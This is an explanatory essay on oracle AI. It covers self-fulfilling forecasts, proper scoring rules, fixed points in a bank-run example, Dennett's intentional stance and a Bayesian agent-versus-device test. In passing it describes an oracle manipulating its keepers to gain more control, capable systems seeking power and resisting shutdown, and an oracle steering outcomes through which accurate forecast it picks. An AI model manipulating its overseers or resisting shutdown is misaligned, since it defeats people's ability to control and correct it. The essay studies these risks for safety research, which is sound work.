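# Describing oracle AI by its goals or by its mechanism: the intentional stance and agent-versus-device inference

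## What does an oracle choose between when its forecast can change the outcome?

An oracle is an AI system whose only output is an answer or a forecast. People read its output and decide what to do next. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave an early definition of an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and discussed various ways of controlling one. Many questions people might put to an oracle are about probabilities, such as how likely a recession is next year or how likely a particular bank is to fail.

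The hope was that an oracle would be safer than an AI that acts for itself. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a capable system that pursues a goal will tend to seek power and resist shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) splits dangerous agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the ways a system has of acting on the world), and argues that the danger requires all three. A designer could then keep the intelligence, leave out the goals and allow very few affordances. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the current case for such a system. It proposes never rewarding a predictor in training for the effects of its forecasts, so that it can forecast what schemers will do without scheming itself. AI systems already have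 more or less the forecasting skill this requires. On questions from the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an oracle might be safer but would remain potentially dangerous. One reason is that a system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry mostly about manipulation, where a clever oracle persuades its keepers to give it more control. But they also describe a much more ordinary case, in which an oracle forecasts that a stock will rise, investors read the forecast and buy, and the stock rises. This can happen without any scheming by the oracle, as long as readers act on the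 forecast. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle precisely so that its answer will inform what they do.

### Grading a forecast

A developer who trains an oracle needs some way to grade its forecasts, but the obvious way rewards exaggeration. Suppose an oracle that reports a probability of p earns p points if the event happens and 1 − p points if it does not. If the oracle believes the probability is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.7.

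A proper scoring rule grades forecasts in a way that rewards reporting one's true belief, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The literature mostly uses two strictly proper rules.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report scores 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61 on average, and a report of 0.9 scores 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.76, which is worse because it is further from zero. The negative of this score is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

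The quadratic rule scores a forecast by doubling the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then subtracting the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. If an oracle believes the probability of an event is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 2 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.58, while reporting 0.9 gives 2 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.50. The difference of 0.08 equals the squared distance between the false report (0.9, 0.1) and the belief (0.7, 0.3). The same relationship holds for any report and any belief, so an honest report always has the highest expected score under this rule.

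Honest forecasts can earn different average scores. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster averages 0.82 when an event's true probability is 0.9, but 0.58 when it is 0.7, because the first event is easier to predict. This difference is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot influence the event's probability.

Saying that an oracle "believes" something is already a choice about how to describe it. Oesterheld and colleagues openly assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the AI, so that its reports can count as honest or dishonest.

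### When the forecast moves the outcome

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. The reaction curve, f(p), is the event's actual probability once the oracle has announced the forecast p. (In the formal set-up of Oesterheld and colleagues, f(p) is what the forecaster itself believes after announcing p. The two are the same for a forecaster that knows its world well enough.) The baseline is the event's probability if the oracle announces nothing. For an eclipse, the reaction curve is a flat line at the baseline, because the forecast doesn't affect the eclipse.

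*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives two simple curves in which the real probability changes with the forecast. In the first, drift, the real probability moves part of the way from the baseline towards the forecast. This may happen with inflation, where people who expect price rises help to cause them. If the baseline is 0.3 and the pull is one half, announcing 0.8 produces a real probability of 0.55. In the second, reversion, a very confident forecast pushes the real probability back towards 0.5. Chan's example is an election in which some voters stay at home because they hear that their candidate is nearly certain to win. By Chan's formula, if the baseline is 0.9, announcing 0.9 lowers the real probability to about 0.64, so the announcement makes an accurate forecast inaccurate.

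The oracle's announcement p is true if the real probability is p once p has been announced, that is, if f(p) = p. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the reaction curve, or a self-fulfilling forecast. The election curve just described has one, at about 0.78.

A fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true once its own effect is counted, can be far from the baseline. In a toy model by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the profit the oracle forecasts. Suppose a company would have made 6 without a forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. If it forecasts 10.5, the company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the forecast is right. That forecast is 75% above the baseline and would look far too optimistic to anyone who ignored its effect. The same logic applies when the oracle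 forecasts probabilities instead of profits.

If the reaction curve is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the real probability jump, there is always at least one fixed point. The gap f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and at most zero when p = 1, because no probability is above 1. Since the gap changes without jumps as p goes from 0 to 1, it must equal zero somewhere in that range, and at that point f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this result to forecasts over more than two outcomes.

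An oracle may have no accurate forecast to choose if the probability of the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose a government rescues a bank whenever the forecast probability of failure is at least 0.5, so that the bank fails with probability 0.1 after any such forecast and 0.8 after any lower one. Only 0.1 or 0.8 could be accurate, but announcing either one makes the other the true probability.

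The argument also doesn't show that there is only one fixed point. There is exactly one if the curve always dampens the forecast, meaning that moving the announcement by one percentage point moves the real probability by at most some fixed fraction of a point. Unless the pull is total, Chan's drift curve does this, and its only fixed point is the baseline. If the world amplifies forecasts instead, there may be several. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to still endorse a forecast after accounting for the effect of releasing it, which is again the condition f(p) = p. They note that several numbers may satisfy it, or none.

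### Three true forecasts of a bank run

The standard small example of several fixed points comes from Oesterheld and colleagues. A newspaper has an AI that forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when they decide whether to take their money out. Withdrawals are what a run consists of, so a gloomier forecast makes a run more likely. The reaction curve is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

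The product of three brackets is the gap between forecast and truth. It vanishes when any one of the brackets is zero, which happens at 0.1, at 0.6 and at 0.9:

- f(0.1) = 0.1 − 1.5 × 0 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.1
- f(0.6) = 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.5 × 0 × (−0.3) = 0.6
- f(0.9) = 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0 = 0.9

If the newspaper prints a 10% chance of a run, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it prints 90%, enough of them hurry to the counter that the chance is 90%. Print 60%, and it is 60%. Other numbers miss:

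| Forecast announced | Real probability of a run | Real minus announced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | +0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

On this curve, the announced chance of a run is never off by more than about eight percentage points, yet the real chance ranges from 8% to almost 95% depending on what the newspaper prints. Requiring accuracy therefore rules out very little that a depositor would care about. Even requiring perfect accuracy leaves three forecasts, one of them nine times as high as another, with no way to rank them, because each has zero error.

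The baseline doesn't help either without further information. The curve shows what happens after each announcement, but not what happens if the newspaper prints nothing. That number might be 0.2 or 0.7, and someone would have to find it out separately.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that people want more than accuracy from a forecaster. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can rely on a forecast that matches the truth, but they add that an oracle should ideally not think about how to influence the world at all or, failing that, should announce good fixed points rather than bad ones. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate once announced. The oracle's choice among them settles the startup's chance of success, which her question left open. In the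 bank example, too, the chance of a run on this curve has no single correct value until the oracle announces its forecast.

The oracle must still have a selection rule, meaning whatever determines which number the newspaper prints. The rule might be a line of code written on purpose or an unplanned side effect of training. Oracles with different selection rules can announce different fixed points on the same curve.

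### The older debate

Social scientists debated self-fulfilling forecasts long before AI was a concern. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts undermine themselves because forecasts of social events, unlike those of natural events, become one of the causes of what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that he concluded economic forecasting was therefore invalid. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton popularised the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his description of it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", which then makes the false idea true. Merton's example was a run on a sound bank.

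The formal reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, in two separate papers. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections in which published forecasts draw voters towards the leader (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (the underdog effect). Both papers argued that a forecaster who knows how the public will react can in principle find a forecast that equals the outcome it causes. Their proof is the fixed-point argument given above, and it also assumes that the public's reaction varies continuously with the forecast. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports Richard Henshel's objection that continuous reaction curves are so unlike real societies that the result would rarely apply. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) has since shown that a forecaster can always find accurate forecasts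 of social events efficiently, however the forecasts influence the data. It uses a statistical notion of accuracy rather than an exact fixed point, and it also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable.

The old debate was mostly about whether a true public forecast exists. The proofs of 1954 established that one does for a continuous curve, but not which one a forecaster will announce when there are several.

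Someone who wants to predict tomorrow's headline about the bank could study how the developers built and trained the oracle and work out which fixed point that procedure reaches. Or they could credit the oracle with a preference, perhaps for calm banks or for events that are easy to predict, and expect the fixed point that best serves it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called roughly this second approach taking the intentional stance. An oracle that prints 0.1 may look as though it wants the bank to survive, but a procedure that happens to settle on low numbers would also print 0.1. Does crediting the oracle with a preference help predict which fixed point it will announce?

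## When, on Dennett's view, is a system rightly described by its goals?

Dennett thought that the way to find out whether something has beliefs and desires is to assume that it does and see how well one can then predict it. He first worked this out for a chess computer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent could use to guess the machine's next move. He was still presenting the theory decades later in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), a chapter for a philosophy handbook.

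### The three stances

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as people do when they expect a dropped stone to fall. In principle, one could predict the chess computer's reply this way by tracing the effects of each keystroke through the circuits, but nobody could do this in practice. With computers, people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, when a simple physical fact, such as the machine being unplugged, can be enough to explain the failure.

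The design stance ignores a thing's physical details and assumes that it will work as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who wants a more exact prediction can look at the design in more detail, such as how the gears fit together, and still ignore what the gears are made of. The method fails when the clock stops working as designed, for instance because someone has filled it with liquid helium.

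Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the code. An opponent did better by finding the best move and expecting the computer to make it. This works only if the program is well designed and the machine runs it correctly.

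The intentional stance often narrows the possibilities without reducing them to one. Dennett says that in a typical chess position very many moves are legal, but perhaps half a dozen have any merit. According to his 1971 paper, the method predicts poorly when the observer doesn't know what information and goals the system has, when the observer is worse than the system at finding the best move, or when the goals don't single out one move as best. An oracle choosing among three accurate forecasts is an example of the last case.

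### What a goal has to add

If successful prediction were the only requirement, everything would have goals. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, and he reports an electrician who told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground. He then supposes that the lectern in front of him believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with those attitudes would stay where it is, so the prediction succeeds, as a similar one would for a stone lying in a field.

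Dennett disqualifies the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it gives nobody any predictive power they lacked before. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. His test is therefore that treating the system as a rational agent must reliably predict behaviour that the observer would otherwise miss or could predict only with far more effort.

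The thermostat is a borderline case, since an engineer can understand it completely without mentioning beliefs. Dennett still includes it as the simplest example of a system with beliefs, though he points out how little its "beliefs" amount to. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so only the wiring makes its internal states about temperature. A system with more ways of sensing and acting is harder to reinterpret like this. Dennett sees no point in the progression from simple to complex systems at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

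Jonathan Bennett largely agreed with Dennett but wanted a stricter rule. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response cover everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many ways, prompted by various sights and smells. If the only thing these episodes have in common is that the animal does something likely to bring it food, then an explanation in terms of food captures what a list of triggers would miss. Bennett calls this the unity condition, which excludes thermostats and gives an observer something definite to look for.

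### The Martian who can predict everything

Dennett's test seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who understand humans the way clever engineers understand thermostats. They can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and so predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the Dow Jones's closing value. They never need to think of anyone as wanting anything. If the intentional stance is only a shortcut for observers who can't do the physics, then humans apparently have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

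Dennett replies that these Martians would still miss a real regularity, however good their predictions are. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, having predicted every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They would fail to see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the effect on the market would have been the same.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. A woman answers the phone, and her side of the call makes clear that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. This success would look like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid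 a collision.

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offered a way to measure what the Martian misses, which answers the objection that the intentional stance is only convenient. He uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few dots wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Nine wrong dots, for example, need about 90 bits, since ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. The description's length doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, so the pattern is there for the Martian too.

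Dennett's best illustration is the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid switches on or off at each tick according to how many of its neighbours are on. That rule determines everything that happens on the grid, and nothing is hidden from an observer. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could also play chess. An observer could predict its next move perfectly by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Or they could work out the best chess move and predict that the computer will make it. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but it would save almost all of the work.

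On Dennett's account, agency is relative to the observer only in that whether it is worth treating a system as an agent depends on what else the observer knows and can calculate. Neither affects how accurate the predictions would be. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategies for predicting it, but by 1981 he was discouraging readers from concluding that belief is in the eye of the beholder.

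More than one description can also meet the criterion, since the same data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two people who credit a woman called Ella with somewhat different beliefs and desires. Each predicts her well overall, but they disagree about some important cases, and each is right in some of those. If neither can find a way to improve, he says, there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. In 1981 he had thought that this problem hardly arises in practice for human beings. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. Human behaviour is like a very long message, whereas an oracle that prints one number per question produces a short one, so rival accounts of what the oracle wants are much more likely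 to fit.

### Two desires an oracle might have

People who say an oracle has goals may mean that it wants its forecasts to be accurate, or that it wants one outcome rather than another. Dennett's test applies very differently to these two claims.

Suppose a newspaper's oracle has made forecasts about runs on a hundred banks, each with the reaction curve from the earlier example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true once announced. The oracle printed 10% every time. If it reports whole percentages, it has 101 possible answers per bank, and recording each answer takes about 6.7 bits. The table shows how much of the record a reader who already knows the reaction curves would still need after being given each description.

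| Description of the oracle | Answers left open per bank | Bits still needed for 100 banks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 666 |
| It wants to be accurate | 3 | 158 |
| It wants to be accurate and, after that, likes predictable worlds | 2 | 100 |
| It wants to be accurate and, after that, likes calm banks | 1 | 0 |
| It prints the lowest accurate number | 1 | 0 |

Saying that the oracle wants to be accurate removes about three quarters of the uncertainty, which makes it a real pattern by Dennett's standard. The observer must know the reaction curve to work out which forecasts would be accurate. If the curve had a single fixed point, the desire for accuracy would remove all the uncertainty. But here it cannot explain why the oracle printed 10% rather than 60% or 90%. Explaining that by the oracle's goals requires adding a second desire.

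This could be a preference for predictable worlds. Under the quadratic scoring rule, an accurate forecast of 10% earns 0.82 on average and an accurate forecast of 60% earns 0.52, so an oracle with this preference would avoid 60%. But the preference would not break a tie between 10% and 90%, which are equally predictable and earn the same score.

An oracle that prefers calm banks would forecast 10% if it put accuracy first. If it cared only about calm, it would print a number close to zero, which on this curve lowers the real chance of a run to about 8%. That forecast would be wrong, but slightly fewer banks would suffer runs. The record of accurate 10% forecasts therefore supports, at most, a preference about outcomes that guides the oracle's choice among accurate forecasts.

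The last row of the table is the problem for this attribution. "It prints the lowest accurate number" fits the record exactly as well as "it likes calm banks", without mentioning any desire. A hundred forecasts that all answer the same question can't separate the two descriptions, but Bennett's unity condition shows what would. Suppose the newspaper asks how likely a bank is to get through the month without a run, and that readers respond to a 90% chance of survival exactly as they would to a 10% chance of a run. The accurate answers are now 10%, 40% and 90%. An oracle that likes calm banks will print 90%. One that prints the lowest accurate number will print 10%, and the bank will probably suffer a run. If the oracle's answers are sometimes high and sometimes low, but all of them keep depositors calm, then the preference captures something that the simple rule about numbers misses.

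### Why the design stance comes first

Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed and the physical and design stances are impractical. Both conditions held for a chess computer in 1971. The second is doubtful for a trained predictor, because its developers know a good deal about what they trained it to do. We can predict the same answers from "its developers trained it to give accurate forecasts" as from "it wants to give accurate forecasts". The first description refers to a purpose, but that purpose is the developers', so we don't have to attribute one to the predictor.

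From that description, an observer still can't tell which of the same three forecasts the oracle will give. As with the alarm clock, the observer needs to look at the design in more detail. Perhaps the oracle starts from a low number and stops at the first accurate forecast it finds. An observer who knew this could predict 10% for every bank in the example, and would also know what answer to expect to the question about survival.

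However, developers may not have this knowledge. If the selection rule is a side effect of training, it may be very hard to find inside a large neural network. The intentional stance could still be useful then. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a pseudonymous summary of Dennett's view for AI safety researchers, discusses a similar case, in which a future language model behaves very much like an agent when given the right prompt. One might explain this from the design stance, as the result of predicting the most likely continuation of the prompt, or by tracing what groups of neurons do. jbkjr argues that if neither kind of explanation is available, the model with that prompt really is an agent.

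The post adds that a system stops looking like an agent once somebody understands its mechanics well enough to predict it better that way. This goes further than Dennett's reply to Nozick allows. The Martians have the best possible mechanical predictions of the stockbroker, and Dennett insists that the pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour is still there. Likewise, if an oracle keeps depositors calm through many different answers to many different questions, discovering exactly how the network does this shouldn't show that the pattern was an illusion. But if the developer finds only a search that starts from low numbers, then attributing a preference to the oracle never described anything beyond that search.

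### Would the pattern hold in a new situation?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry in a comment on jbkjr's post. He accepted Dennett's account as a description of how people use the concept of agency, but thought it could not support arguments about the risks of AI. People who make those arguments predict that an advanced system will do something it has never done before, with catastrophic results, and they usually explain this by saying that the system pursues the wrong goal. But if having a goal just means being predictable by the intentional strategy, the strategy's success so far, in situations without a catastrophe, is no reason to expect it to work in one with a catastrophe. Shah said that a reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends across systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to favour.

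jbkjr replied that one can require an intentional description to predict well in new situations too, and not only to fit what has already happened. Building such a description does take further assumptions about how the system works inside. But those assumptions explain why the description carries over to new cases, and they don't replace it as an account of what people mean by an agent. Shah agreed with all of this. The reply saves Dennett's concept, but it also concedes that somebody who has only watched a system succeed in familiar cases has no right yet to extrapolate from its supposed goals.

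Dennett had allowed for this concession. *True Believers* separates how the intentional strategy works from why it works, and gives two kinds of answer to the second question. The easy answer for human beings is that evolution designed them to be rational. Dennett calls this true but uninformative, because the hard part is explaining how the brain's machinery produces behaviour that fits the pattern. For a thermostat, engineers can give both answers.

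Even the easy answer treats the oracle's two desires differently. Training rewarded accuracy, so there is some reason to expect accurate forecasts on new questions, at least those that resemble the training questions. There is no similar reason to expect the oracle to prefer calm banks unless something in training favoured calm. Bengio and colleagues want to rule that out by never rewarding a predictor for the effects of its forecasts. If they succeed, and the oracle still prints 10% a hundred times in a row, the likelier explanation is some feature of its search. An editor who had concluded from those forecasts that the oracle favoured the banks would then be badly surprised when the newspaper first asked it about a bank's chances of survival.

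## How does the Bayesian agent-versus-device test work?

Dennett judged descriptions by how well they predict and how much work they save, but he gave no procedure for scoring two rival descriptions of one system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) provides one, which calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. It uses only a record of what the system received and did, not its internal workings.

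In this test, describing a system as a device means stating directly which outputs follow which inputs. Describing it as an agent means naming a goal and deriving the outputs as good ways of reaching it. One system can have both descriptions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that looks at the board and produces a move without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. A direct description of that network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A purely reactive mechanism can therefore still count as an agent.

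### Averaging over devices and over agents

Bayes' rule needs to know how probable the observed behaviour was under each hypothesis. "It is a device" gives no such number by itself, because some device or other could do anything at all. Orseau and colleagues get a number by averaging over many particular devices. Let x be the sequence of inputs so far and y the sequence of outputs. The device mixture is

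M_D(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x).

The sum runs over every device d that the observer considers. The term d(y | x) is the probability that this device would produce the outputs y on receiving the inputs x, and w_d is the weight that the observer gives it before seeing any behaviour. The weights add up to 1. The agent mixture has the same form:

M_G(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x).

Here u is a goal, represented as a function that scores each history between 0 and 1. The goal's weight is w_u, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent pursuing it would produce the outputs y.

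The observer starts with even odds, a probability of ½ for "agent" and ½ for "device". By Bayes' rule, the probability of "agent" after seeing the behaviour is

P(agent | x, y) = M_G(y | x) / (M_G(y | x) + M_D(y | x)).

The two halves cancel, so the posterior odds are just M_G divided by M_D.

Averaging keeps a very flexible family of descriptions from winning automatically. If the observer considers a device for every possible behaviour, one of them will fit perfectly, but its starting weight will be tiny. A device with a weight of 1/1000 that predicts every output with certainty adds only 1/1000 to the probability the mixture gives those outputs. In Dennett's terms, it takes about ten bits to pick that device out. Orseau and colleagues discuss mixtures that include every computable device, but their experiments use a small family whose mixture a computer can calculate exactly.

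### From a goal to a probability

The observer predicts what an agent with a given goal would do by working out which actions are best. An action's value is its immediate score plus the discounted value of what follows if the agent keeps choosing the best actions. In a maze where reaching the goal scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the observer can calculate these values backwards from the goal. With a discount of 0.9, a move that reaches the goal is worth 1, a move that leaves the agent one move away is worth 0.9, and a move that leaves it two moves away is worth 0.81. The best moves are therefore the ones on a shortest route, and sometimes two of them tie.

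A single wrong action would rule out an agent that never errs, so each agent also has an error rate, ε. Suppose an agent has A possible actions and b of them are best. It takes each of the best actions with probability (1 − ε)/b and each of the others with probability ε/(A − b).

The observer doesn't know the error rate and so averages over all rates from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. Take the simplest case, in which the system has two options at every step and exactly one of them is best. If it chose the best option k times in T steps, then

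π_u(y | x) = ∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^k ε^(T − k) dε = 1/(T + 1) ÷ C(T, k),

where C(T, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to pick k steps out of T. The result makes sense without the integral. Someone who knows nothing about the error rate should think every number of best choices from 0 to T equally likely, which gives 1/(T + 1). They should also think that those choices could equally well have come in any order, and there are C(T, k) orders.

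Over ten steps, a record of ten best choices gets a probability of 1/11, or about 0.091. A record with nine best choices gets 1/(11 × 10), or about 0.0091. A record with five gets 1/(11 × 252), or about 0.00036. That is lower than the 0.00098 it would get if the choices were coin tosses, so being right half the time is evidence against having the goal.

With two options, the formula can't distinguish a system that always finds the goal from one that always avoids it. Zero best choices out of ten get a probability of 1/11, the same as ten out of ten, because the average includes error rates close to 1. The problem mostly disappears when there are several ways to be wrong. With four options, of which b are best, the observer also multiplies by 1/b for each best choice and by 1/(4 − b) for each other choice. If one option is best each time, ten wrong choices then get a probability of about one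 in 650,000.

### From a table to a probability

Each device in the experiments is a table that gives a move for every context. A context is the kind of cell in front of the system and the direction it last moved. One such table amounts to the rule "keep going, but turn if there is a wall ahead". With six kinds of cell and four directions, each table has 24 rows. Each row can contain any of four moves, so there are more than 10^14 different tables.

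Devices can be erratic too, so each row holds a probability for every action instead of naming one. The observer again treats all possible probabilities as equally likely and averages over them, which gives

M_D(y | x) = Π_c [ (A − 1)! × Π_i T_c,i! / (T_c + A − 1)! ].

The outer product runs over the contexts c, and the inner product runs over the A actions. T_c,i is the number of times the system took action i in context c, T_c is the number of times it was in that context, and the exclamation marks are factorials.

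The formula amounts to learning each row by counting. If the system has been in a context n times and took a certain action on m of them, the observer expects that action next time with probability (m + 1)/(n + A). With four directions (A = 4), the observer starts by treating each as equally likely, then expects a move more each time the system repeats it. The probability of making the same move three times in one context is therefore 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/20.

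### Ten forks in a corridor

Suppose a system comes to a fork ten times. A balloon is on the left five times and on the right five times, and the system can see where it is. The only goal considered is to reach the balloon. The device table has two rows, one for each balloon position.

| What the system does | M_G (agent) | M_D (device) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the balloon every time | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
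| Goes to the balloon nine times out of ten | 1/110 | 1/180 | 0.62 |
| Always turns left | 1/2772 | 1/36 | 0.01 |

A system that always turns left is clearly a device. But if a system chooses correctly ten times out of ten, the evidence favours "agent" by only about three to one, because a two-row lookup table describes its behaviour nearly as well as a goal does.

Now suppose the ten forks all look different, so that the table needs ten rows, each used once. Under the device mixture, what the observer learns at one fork doesn't help predict the choice at the next, so each choice has a probability of ½ and all ten together have a probability of 1/1024. The agent mixture still gives 1/11, because the goal determines the right turning however the fork looks. The odds in favour of "agent" rise to 93 to 1. This illustrates Bennett's unity condition, under which explaining a system by a goal is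 justified when the goal covers many situations that would otherwise each need their own rule.

### Six paths through a maze

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The four possible goals, one for each balloon, have equal weights. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so only its path differs across the six tests.

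Each result is a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the whole path. Lower scores are better, and a score lower by 1 multiplies the odds in favor of that mixture by about 2.7. Guessing at random among four directions gives a score of ln 4, or about 1.39, per step.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description, with approximate odds |
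|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, over 30 million to 1 |
| Switching goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

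The triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, which none of the four goals explains. A tight circle needs only four rows of the table, each with one move that the triangle repeats about six times. By the counting rule, that comes to about 17.7, close to the reported 18.01.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent score fell from 37.48 to 11.31, while the device score hardly changed. "Agent" won because the goal described the triangle's behavior very well, although the table still described it fairly well.

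The roundabout route took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, and the shortest route takes 36. The wasted moves made the agent mixture's score much worse, but the device mixture scored even worse because the balloon is hard to reach and a table of local rules doesn't explain how the triangle got there. Both scores were still better than the 91.5 that guessing would score over 66 steps.

Wall-following may look purposeful, and Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. They think that this impression fades once one sees how simple the rule is. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation never compared that goal with the rule. It showed only that the rule beats wanting a balloon. (The two scores for this path differ by 25.46, while the posterior probability in the paper implies a difference of 17.24, so one of the figures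 must be a slip. "Device" wins easily on either.)

Both mixtures predicted the random path slightly worse than guessing, which would give a negative log-likelihood of about 138.6 over 100 steps. Yet the posterior probability of "device" was 0.92. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the method has no "neither" option. Someone who saw only the posterior would think the triangle was probably a device, and would need the likelihoods to see that the device description predicted the path no better than guessing.

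These results probably match what most people would say about the six paths. Orseau and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest comparing the method's results with human judgements.

### An agent that changes its mind

In the switching test, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. No single goal explains this path, because whichever balloon the observer assumes, a long stretch of the route looks like a series of mistakes. When agents were assumed to keep one goal throughout, the agent score was 92.14, far worse than the device score of 64.49. That would make "device" the better description by about a trillion to one.

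People often change goals halfway, as the psychologist Chris Baker and colleagues had pointed out in 2009. Orseau and colleagues allowed for this with a switching prior, a technique from data compression that averages over all possible sequences of goals. After step t, the observer updates the weight of each goal by Bayes' rule and then mixes in some of its starting weight:

new weight = t/(t + 1) × updated weight + 1/(t + 1) × starting weight.

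A goal that the evidence has nearly ruled out can therefore recover. With four goals, each starts with a weight of ¼, so after step 19 none can have a weight below 1/80. If the triangle then turns round and heads for a balloon that had seemed a very unlikely goal, that goal's weight can rise again within a few steps.

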